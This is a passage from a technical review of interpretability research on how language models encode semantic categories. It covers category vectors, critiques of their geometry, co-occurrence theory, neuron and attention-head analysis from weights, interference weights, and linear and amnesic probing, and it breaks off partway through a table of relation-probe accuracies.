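The isolation is good on average but looser for individual words. With a spread of 1.2, the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile can easily change by a factor of three. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that such off-target effects are partly predictable from the correlations between features. The numbers in the table come from the weights alone, because the change in a logit difference is the same inner product for every prompt. Choe and colleagues also fitted these vectors to all the words, including those they measured. The test therefore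 shows that the unembedding vectors allow a fairly clean shift, but not that a running model ever makes one.

Whitening the unembedding vectors also gives no information about angles at earlier layers, and the method requires single-token words for each concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, for multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth".

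### The same geometry from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with classes of random words, which should not produce right angles and polytopes, and found the same patterns. They also plotted words for joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, but which looked perpendicular. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

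The core of the proof is that whitening pushes token vectors towards mutual right angles. If the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make them all orthogonal. Take six such vectors of length one, for " Peach", " Bus", " Pen", " Flute", " Train" and " Mango". Call all six of them "zorps" and the first three "blims". The average of the zorps has an inner product of 1/6 with each member, and its squared length is also 1/6, so it meets the definition of a category vector. Its inner product with the average of the blims is 1/6 as well. Hence

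$$c_{\text{zorp}}\cdot(c_{\text{blim}} - c_{\text{zorp}}) = \tfrac16 - \tfrac16 = 0$$

The right angle comes from the fact that every blim is a zorp, whatever the words mean.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be exactly orthogonal. But two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 here, which makes them nearly orthogonal. Polytopes arise by chance even more easily, since four random points in a space of that size practically always form a tetrahedron.

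The objection rules out the polytopes as evidence, since a simplex would appear for any set of classes. Real classes could still differ from arbitrary ones in how tightly their words cluster at the corners. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also obtained simplices, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those for animals.

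The result for right angles is more complicated. In a revised version, Choe and colleagues added controls and found that shuffled vectors do produce right angles when the estimates use all the words. They explain this by set inclusion, much as in the zorp example. They then removed the inclusion by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each class. The cosine similarities stayed near 0 for the original vectors but moved away from 0 for the shuffled ones, with a reported value of −0.2.

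A short calculation gives a value of that size. With shuffled vectors, a class average contains only sampling noise, and using 70% of the words multiplies its squared length by 1/0.7. Its inner product with the child's average depends on how many words the two samples share, and on average it doesn't change. If the parent class is twice as large as the child, the cosine similarity is about −0.24. Real animal words share a component that remains when the sample changes, so mammal words still project onto the animal vector about as far as animal words in general do. This result reflects the words' meanings, and nonsense classes do not reproduce it.

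Another control is weaker than it looks. Choe and colleagues replaced each parent with a random class, found cosine similarities far from 0, and took this as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. However, the vectors $a$ and $b$ of two unrelated classes should be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and if they are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between $a-b$ and $b$ is −0.71. High dimensions alone should therefore produce similarities far from 0 in this control.

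The critique also doesn't affect the results for held-out words or the similarity between siblings, because shuffling removes both. Choe's team replied that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. With the critics' own word lists, the vectors for joy and sadness had a cosine similarity of 0.22, and the vectors for sadness and "sadness minus joy" had a cosine similarity of 0.68 rather than 0.

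The critics acknowledged that the new controls were much better but remained concerned about steering if opposite concepts do not have opposing vectors. An ideal sadness vector is designed so that subtracting it favours joyful words no more than " bus", just as subtracting the dog class vector would not favour " wolf" over " screwdriver".

### Geometry from word co-occurrence

If the class structure in the unembedding vectors is real, training must have put it there. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. Their theory concerns word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. Up to an approximation, its vectors come from the largest eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix

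$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a window of text and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if they were unrelated. An entry is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that co-occur three times as often as chance.

Nava and Wyart assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the words in the WordNet tree and falls as the distance grows. In English Wikipedia, the average does fall with distance, roughly exponentially. Their fitted curve, $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, gives these values for a small tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish":

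| Distance $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | bird, bird | bird, animal | bird, fish | bird, plant | bird, flower |
| $M_{ij}$ | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An eigenvector assigns a number to each word such that multiplying by $M$ scales all the numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. One such vector assigns +1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to the rest. Multiplying by $M$ gives "bird" the value 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 and "fish" the value −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so their contributions to it cancel and it stays at 0. The split between bird and fish is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and so is the split between flower and tree.

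Consider a vector that assigns +1 to "plant", "flower" and "tree", −1 to "animal", "bird" and "fish", and 0 to "organism". Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives about 2.6 for "flower", which is 1.97 from "flower" itself, 0.57 from "plant" and 0.17 from "tree", minus less than 0.1 from the animal words. The result for "plant" is about 2.8. With slightly larger starting values for "plant" and "animal", the vector is an exact eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.71. A broad split has a larger eigenvalue than a narrow one because related words on the same side add to each word's result.

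The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to an eigenvector that is positive for all seven words and so doesn't separate the branches. The next eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the two after it make the finer splits. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from coarse to fine, holds in any regular tree if $M_{ij}$ is positive and decreases with distance. A word2vec model that keeps only a few dimensions would therefore keep the broad categories and lose the narrow ones.

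They tested the prediction on sampled subtrees of 15 words each, because real WordNet branches are irregular, and removed ambiguous words first. They took up to 5,000 subtrees for each root word and measured how much the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the actual vectors overlapped with the predicted space. In word2vec, the overlap was clearly greater than after shuffling the vectors among the words, for trees under "organism", "cognition" and the other roots. The unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B also passed this test. The result was similar with and without whitening, so Golechha and colleagues' explanation does not account for it.

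Nava and Wyart then built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and applied Choe and colleagues' test to them with separate 70% samples. "Child minus parent" was again nearly perpendicular to the parent. The right angles therefore don't show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, or that training arranged the vectors to produce clean shifts. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

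The evidence doesn't fully support the second half of that sentence, at least for transformers. The theory doesn't describe how a transformer trains, and learning much of the same co-occurrence helps a model predict the next word, so it is hard to say which of the two shaped Gemma's vectors. Either way, if animal words have a common component, a model can raise all their scores together with one vector.

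### When classes appear in training

Simple linear models fit the directions with the largest eigenvalues first during training, so a language model might also learn broad classes before individual words. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 450 checkpoints saved over 400,000 training steps. They studied verb classes, which differ in the nouns that follow them. For example, the model should predict a recipient after "gave away free burritos to the" and a place after "goes to the".

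For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-token distributions over many sentences, then measured how much the averages differed between pairs of verbs. If the model learns classes of verbs first, its predictions for giving verbs should diverge from those for motion verbs while its predictions for "give" and "sell" are still nearly the same. If it learns verbs one at a time, the predictions for "give" and "sell" should diverge before those for the two classes do.

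The groups separated about 50 steps before verbs within a group began to differ. The result was less clear for verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", which both take "with", because differences within and between these groups appeared at the same time. Differences between the groups peaked early, at step 3,000 in the first comparison and step 1,000 in the second, while verbs of the same group kept diverging until training ended.

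A lead of 50 steps is short, and it depends partly on how one defines the start of each change. The comparison with a simpler learner is more convincing. Jian and Manning built vectors for the giving and motion verbs by counting the words that occur with each verb in the same training text. With little data, the giving verbs differed from one another haphazardly, and the two groups separated consistently only after more data had made the giving verbs alike. The early classes in GPT-2 therefore depend on how the model learns from the text, not only on the text itself.

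Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, offer a possible reason. They analyse a transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers and starts from very small weights. Early in training, one term dominates the gradient of each weight matrix, and they can write the weights after $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ in terms of simple statistics of the text:

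$$W_{\text{out}} \approx s\eta\,B, \qquad V \approx \tbinom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top$$

$W_{\text{out}}$ turns the final state into logits, and $V$ determines what attention takes from earlier tokens. $B$ records which token tends to follow which, and $\Phi$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in a token's context, both relative to an average. The weights that determine where the model attends grow only with the fourth power of the learning rate. When $s\eta$ is 0.05, the coefficients are 0.05 for $W_{\text{out}}$, roughly 0.001 for $V$, and below one millionth for the attention pattern. The model therefore learns pairs of adjacent tokens long before it learns which earlier tokens to attend to.

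The product of the two matrices, which gives an earlier token's effect on the logits, is proportional to $\Phi^\top B^\top B$. The factor $B^\top B$ reflects classes of similar tokens. Im and colleagues call it the interchangeability mapping, because its entry for two tokens is large when they tend to follow the same words. Suppose " peach" comes after "ripe" 60% of the time and after "the" 40%, " plum" comes after each half the time, and " bus" comes after "parked" 60% of the time and after "the" 40%. Leaving aside word frequency and centring, " peach" scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 with " plum" and only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with " bus". If "orchard" often precedes " peach" in the training text, it will therefore also raise the logit of " plum", even if "orchard" and " plum" never occur together.

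Early in training, a model of this kind generalises from one member of a class to the others without a separate category vector. Its classes are rough, since " bus" also gains a little just by being a noun that follows "the", and common words gain more than rare ones. Im and colleagues found that the learned weights of an attention-only transformer stayed close to these formulas even after the early stage. But their theoretical model gives every token its own coordinate, so it doesn't explain how a real model fits the classes into a few thousand dimensions.

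## What the weights alone show

If one vector can raise the logits of a whole class of tokens, some component of the model has to add that vector. One can look for this component without running the model, by multiplying each candidate's output weights by the unembedding vectors to see which tokens' logits it raises.

### What a neuron adds to each logit

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied this idea to feed-forward layers. A neuron $n$ adds its output vector $o_n$ to the stream, multiplied by its activation $m_n$. Its direct contribution to the logit of token $w$ is therefore

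$$\Delta z_w = m_n\,(o_n\cdot u_w)$$

The text affects only the activation $m_n$. The inner product is a fixed score for each token, so a neuron has a single ranking of the whole vocabulary, and $m_n$ determines how strongly the neuron applies it. For example, if a neuron's score were 0.5 for every fruit token and 0 for every other token, an activation of 4 would raise every fruit logit by 2.

Geva and colleagues checked whether real neurons resemble this by sampling 280 of them from two small models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in language processing read each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for patterns shared by at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another consisted of words like "which", "whose" and "whom".

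People can find patterns even in random lists, so the students also read lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2, they matched 37% of the real neurons' tokens to a pattern, against 16% for the random vectors. The relative gap was wider for patterns of meaning, at 24.9% against 4%. In the Wikipedia model, the figures for all patterns were 55.1% and 22.7%, and every match in the random lists was a set of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary.

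So some neurons favour words of one kind, but the lists are weaker evidence that they shift a whole class evenly. Thirty tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the students did not check how many drinks were missing from the top of the list or whether "tea" and "soda" had similar scores. The burgers and sushi suggest that the class is closer to "things on a menu" than to "drinks". Most of the GPT-2 tokens also fitted no pattern, although Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns because isolated tokens and word fragments are hard to judge.

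*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a measure that needs no human readers, the kurtosis of a neuron's token scores. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above or below all the others, and the paper reports that this is the case for neurons that strongly promote one coherent concept. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron with mixed meanings into several "vocabulary channels" by searching for high-kurtosis directions within the neuron's weights.

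### Raising and lowering a class

A neuron can lower tokens as well as raise them. Geva and colleagues compared the two in a 24-layer GPT-2, using 2,000 examples from Wikipedia. They applied the logit lens before and after each feed-forward layer and looked for two kinds of event. In one, the model's eventual answer took first place and kept it. In the other, the leading token lost its place. For each event they recorded how much the ten neurons with the largest outputs added to that token's logit:

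| Event | Highest of the ten | Mean | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eventual answer takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| The leading token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

On net, the feed-forward layers had barely lowered the scores of the tokens that lost the lead. Geva and colleagues conclude that these layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a leading token loses its place because other tokens' scores rise above its own.

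The conclusion depends on measuring each contribution against zero, since a token that gains 0.1 falls relative to competitors that gain 2. The pattern also does not hold in the last two layers, where some neurons strongly lower the leading token's score.

Some neurons specialise in lowering a class of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one neuron that raises the tokens for numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and others that lower year tokens. The neurons that lower year tokens are active far more often when the next token is in fact a year. According to the paper, several imperfect neurons, some raising year tokens and some lowering them, together give a better-calibrated probability than one neuron could. A neuron that lowers a class is therefore not necessarily part of a mechanism for avoiding that class.

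*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looked at the bottom of the neurons' token rankings as well as the top. Over 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens write a vector that points away from those tokens, which a list of the 30 highest-scoring tokens could not show. This pattern makes sense if the stream has to change from a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one.

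Geva and colleagues also tested whether their labels predict how a neuron affects generated text. They chose ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons selected by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%, so a list of harmless tokens was not enough to identify a useful neuron.

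### The "dog" neuron

The same projection can label a neuron by what it responds to. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended it to all the weights of a transformer, including neurons' input vectors. The method assumes that the residual stream already resembles a next-token prediction at the layer being analyzed, which is more plausible late in the model than early.

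Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in under ten seconds. The method treats each neuron's input vector as if it were a final state and computes the token probabilities it would produce. For the token "dog", neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out, and its other top tokens included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages.

Davies then clamped the neuron, holding its value fixed whatever the text. After "My favourite animal is", strongly positive values raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9 and strongly negative ones reduced it to zero. With the value fixed at 145, the chat version of the model always chose dogs when asked about its favourite animal, whereas the unmodified model also named elephants, cats and sloths.

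The experiment shows that the neuron can control this answer. It is weaker evidence that the neuron normally does so, because Davies calls 145 an arbitrarily high value and does not compare it with the neuron's values on ordinary text. The neuron also promotes one kind of animal over the others, so it looks more like a separate boost to one member of the category than a shared direction for animals.

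A "California" neuron in the last layer behaved differently. Its input weights matched "California", "Sacramento" and "LA", but clamping it to a strongly negative value made "California" almost certain after "I live in". This may be because its output vector points away from "California", so that the neuron normally makes the word it detects less likely. That would fit with *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), which compares neurons' input and output weights in OLMo-7B and notes that neurons that specialise in raising or lowering the probability of particular tokens tend to appear in the last layers. Davies's labels use only the input weights, so they cannot show whether a neuron makes a word more or less likely.

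Rarer concepts may not have their own neuron. When Davies searched for "Dumbledore", the method returned a neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards in general. Sherlock Holmes did have a dedicated neuron.

### Attention heads that name a class

For an attention head, the corresponding calculation gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. If the head attends fully to token $s$, and the stream there still equals the token's embedding $e_s$, the head's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

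$$M_{st} = e_s\,W_V W_O\,u_t$$

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used such tables to look for heads that perform any of 20 operations, including naming the class of a thing. For that operation, they collected pairs such as "tiger" and "animal", or "carp" and "fish". A head's score is the share of pairs for which the class name is among the 10 tokens that the head raises most (25 in Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). They counted a head as performing the operation if it scored at least 15%.

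| Model | Heads that raise the class name | Heads that lower it | Best head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 17 | 2 | 43% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 3 | 72% |
| Pythia 12B | 19 | 6 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | just under 15% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 13 | 4 | 52% |

Random matrices almost never reached the 15% threshold for any operation. In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed for at least one operation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. In the other models, no random matrix passed.

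Most of these heads are in the middle and upper layers, where the stream no longer equals a token's embedding. For all models except the largest Llama, Elhelo and Geva therefore passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer before computing the table. They also checked the tables against real runs, using prompts like "This is a document about" followed by the name of the thing. The heads' scores from the weights correlated with the scores from their actual outputs at 0.87 in Pythia 12B and 0.73 in Llama-3.1 8B.

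The heads also matter for the model's answers. Pythia 12B named the right class 78% of the time. When Elhelo and Geva disabled up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last position, accuracy fell to 39%. Disabling the same number of other heads reduced it only to 68%. Disabling the class-naming heads barely changed accuracy on unrelated tasks, which fell from 90% to 87%.

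These heads map a member to its class. Completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" requires the opposite, since the prompt names the class and the model has to supply a member. The table also leaves out the queries and keys, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to " tiger", but not whether it would attend there. The filter heads use their queries and keys to select the fruit in the options prompt, so this method would not capture the main part of what they do.

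One can also run the calculation backwards. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) start from a difference between logits, such as " she" minus " he", and multiply by a head's matrices to find the input direction that increases it:

$$d = W_V W_O\,(u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}})$$

The same formula would work with the average unembedding vector of fruits minus that of vegetables. Dunefsky and Cohan found that normalisation hardly changes the result, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between directions computed with and without it. The method is harder to apply to neurons because their response is not linear, so it has to approximate that response around a chosen input.

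### How a neuron detects the topic of a text

Most of these calculations start or end with a single component. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, follows a computation from the input tokens through several heads to a neuron. The paper also examines a different kind of category, the topic or style of the surrounding text, which may have little to do with the class of the current or next token.

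The heads are in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where each position's input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Gibson approximates each key as a part that depends on the token plus a part that depends on the position. The softmax turns this sum into a product, and the weight on position $i$ becomes

$$a_i = \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the head's preference for that position and $c(x_i)$ its preference for the token there. For a given current token and position, both are fixed numbers that one can compute from the weights. The approximation is close, typically moving only about 5% of the attention to other positions.

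The denominator is an obstacle because it depends on every token in the text. But six of the layer's twelve heads spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. For these heads, the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it varies little. If $c$ varied by 30% from token to token and a head weighted 50 independent tokens equally, the denominator would vary by only $30\%/\sqrt{50}$, or about 4%.

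Gibson therefore measures the denominators once, on a "calibration text" with an ordinary share of words like "the" and "of", and treats them as constants. After that, each token in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution $k_n(t)$ to the input of neuron $n$. One computes it by multiplying the token's embedding by the value and output matrices of the six heads and then by the neuron's input vector, and weighting each head by its $c(t)$ over its denominator. The six heads prefer similar positions, so a single set of position weights is enough:

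$$\text{input to neuron } n \approx \sum_i p_i\,k_n(x_i)$$

This is a weighted count of clues. Suppose "colour" and "favour" each contribute 6 to a neuron, "color" contributes −6, and all other tokens contribute nothing. If the heads weight 50 tokens equally, two British spellings add 12/50, or 0.24, and one American spelling subtracts 0.12.

GPT-2 small has a similar neuron, number 704. The tokens that contribute most to it include "UK", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "whilst", and those that contribute least include "mom", "favor", "color" and "Texas". Fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" are also near the top, presumably because the tokeniser splits British spellings such as "recognise". The American spelling "recognize" is a single token and is near the bottom.

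Gibson found such neurons by keeping only those with at least 20 tokens whose contribution was above 5. Most correspond to a recognisable topic, such as astronomy, religion, music or programming. Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so that text supplied only the typical size of the denominators, not the topic.

To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and compared the predicted input from the six heads with the actual input. The median correlation across the neurons was 0.95. The approximation is less accurate on texts with an unusual share of common words. It systematically underestimated the input to the neuron for religious texts when the model read the Bible.

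The method covers one layer of an old model, and it does not carry over easily to models with rotary position embeddings, in which the positions of two tokens can change which one a head attends to more. Because the method stops at the neuron's input, it explains how the model computes the topic but not how later layers use it.

### Large weights that never help

All these methods assume that a large number in a table of weights reflects something the model has learned to do. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines a reason to doubt this. A model represents more features than its stream has dimensions, so the connections between features have to share dimensions. Strengthening a useful connection can therefore create a large, useless one elsewhere, called an interference weight.

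In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The direct path from the current token to the next has almost 16.8 million token pairs, but the embedding and unembedding vectors that determine their weights contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each pair's weight separately.

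In one example, the text so far is "ACETYLCHOLIN" and the correct next token is "E". The largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still predicts "E" because other paths lower the score of "utions".

Turner and colleagues use two measures to distinguish such weights from useful ones. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is approximately

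$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effect of about 0.000008 each time its source is active. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 30% has an effect of 0.105, some 13,000 times as much.

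Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct next token, so for the same kind of weight

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j\text{ is next}}\right]$$

The first term is negative whenever a positive weight is active, because promoting $j$ takes probability from the other tokens. The second term offsets this when $j$ is the correct token. "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", so the weight between them is harmful whenever it has any effect. The harm is small, since the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which follow "IN" in capitalised words.

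Large weights can also be meaningful. Turner and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with the features of a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the feed-forward layer's output using units with clearer meanings. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness changes little. A feature that responds mainly to French word endings is harder to interpret because its largest weights promote Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those tokens down, but some harmful weights remain near the top.

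A component can therefore be useful even if its list of top tokens is meaningless, since its important weights may be further down the ranking. A large weight towards a class also isn't enough to show that a model uses it. The weights alone weren't enough to read the French feature correctly, which also required statistics from about 537 million tokens of text.

Most weights in the expanded description of the whole model were dispensable. It has 331 million weights, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But keeping 30% still leaves about 99 million weights, for a model with only 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that making the description short enough to read would require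 better units than tokens and transcoder features.

The extent of interference in large models is less certain, because measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation even in this model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many feature-to-feature weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens.

An alternative is to train models with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to be zero during training. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. However, greater sparsity made the models less capable. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such small, readable circuits sometimes misrepresented what the model computes.

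## Reading categories from activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

A model's weights show what a component would add to the residual stream if it were active. Researchers read the model's activations to find out whether a category is present while the model processes a text. They either train a probe for a category they chose in advance or train a sparse autoencoder and look for categories among its latents.

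### How to build a category probe

To build a linear probe for fruits, a researcher chooses a layer, records the residual stream vector $x$ at a few hundred labelled words, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the following probability is high for fruits and low for everything else:

$$P(\text{fruit}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training words, so the researcher sets some words aside before training and scores the probe only on those. If a word has several tokens, the researcher also has to choose which vector to read. Many researchers use the last token's vector or an average over the tokens, and Linear Hierarchical Encoding is one method designed for longer names.

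Accuracy is misleading when a class is rare. If 5% of the words are fruits, a probe that labels every word "not fruit" is right 95% of the time. A common alternative is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two fruits score 3 and 1 and two other words score 2 and 0, the fruit has the higher score in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

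### What a score has to beat

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a more demanding version. They assign each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

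They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer, with 45 parts of speech as the real labels. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored about the same on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control. The larger probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have achieved most of it by memorising.

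*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a control task. This matters less for semantic categories, since a peach is a fruit in nearly every sentence. Another limitation is that a probe cannot predict a random label for a word that was not in its training set, so every probe scores at chance on the control task when it is tested on held-out words. Selectivity then adds nothing to the ordinary score, and it is the use of held-out words that rules out memorisation.

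A test on held-out words can still be too easy. If "trout" is in the training set and "salmon" in the test set, a probe for animals can succeed by detecting fish. A stricter test holds out a whole subtree of the hierarchy, for example by training on mammals and birds and testing on fish. The probe should pass this test if the model has one shared direction for animals. If the model has unrelated directions for mammals, birds and fish, the probe should fail, even though it could pass the first test. A probe that separates fruits from verbs may have found "is a noun", so the non-members should include vegetables.

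A probe can also learn a word's position, for instance if the fruit usually comes second in the list. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. Its probes predict which states will work when patched into another run. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, their AUC was on average 0.284 higher than that of probes trained on the shuffled labels, so they had learned more than position.

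### Removing what the probe found

These controls test what a probe can read, but not whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting the information and checking the output. They train a linear classifier for a property, remove the directions it relies on from every vector, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat. They stop when the classifier is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

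The model was BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, and the vectors came from its last layer. Unmodified, it predicted about 57% of the masked words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of named entity (person, place and so on) | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
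| Part of speech | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than guessing, yet removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. The probe for named entities, the property most like a semantic category, was only five points more accurate than guessing, but removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by nine points. In a related experiment with unmasked words, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation across six properties between probe accuracy and the property's importance to the model.

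The result for phrase starts applies only to the last layer, since BERT may have used them in earlier layers. Removing 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions could delete other information besides parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues checked this by supplying the deleted labels separately and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for all three properties in the table, but the extra training and the correct labels would have helped regardless of what else was deleted.

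Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, instead compared 32 models to see whether a model makes fewer grammatical errors if a probe can read sentence structure from it more accurately. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe to recover which word in a sentence depends on which. They then measured how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant, using 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs.

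Probe accuracy explained at most about 5% of the differences between models, and none of the three overall relationships was statistically significant. Two of the probes did predict the models' accuracy on one group of tests, which check whether words like "herself" agree with their noun. But a control probe that reads only similarity of word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, where no relationship was expected, so Agarwal and colleagues treat isolated correlations with caution. For some difficult tests, they also checked whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases.

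This study is about syntax, and a comparison between models can miss that they all rely on what the probe reads. If all 32 represent grammar well enough, their errors will have other causes, and probe accuracy will not predict those errors. The result does show that one can't use a probe's score to estimate how well a model will perform.

### Relations between words

A model may represent "dog" and "animal" without representing that one is a kind of the other. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise such relations in three models. They took 1,000 word pairs per relation from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into neutral sentences like "The word A relates to B". No word appeared in both the training and the test set. The probe read the average vector of the sentence and chose among five labels, so guessing would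 give about 0.20. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy (opposites) | happy, sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy (second word more specific) | dog, beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
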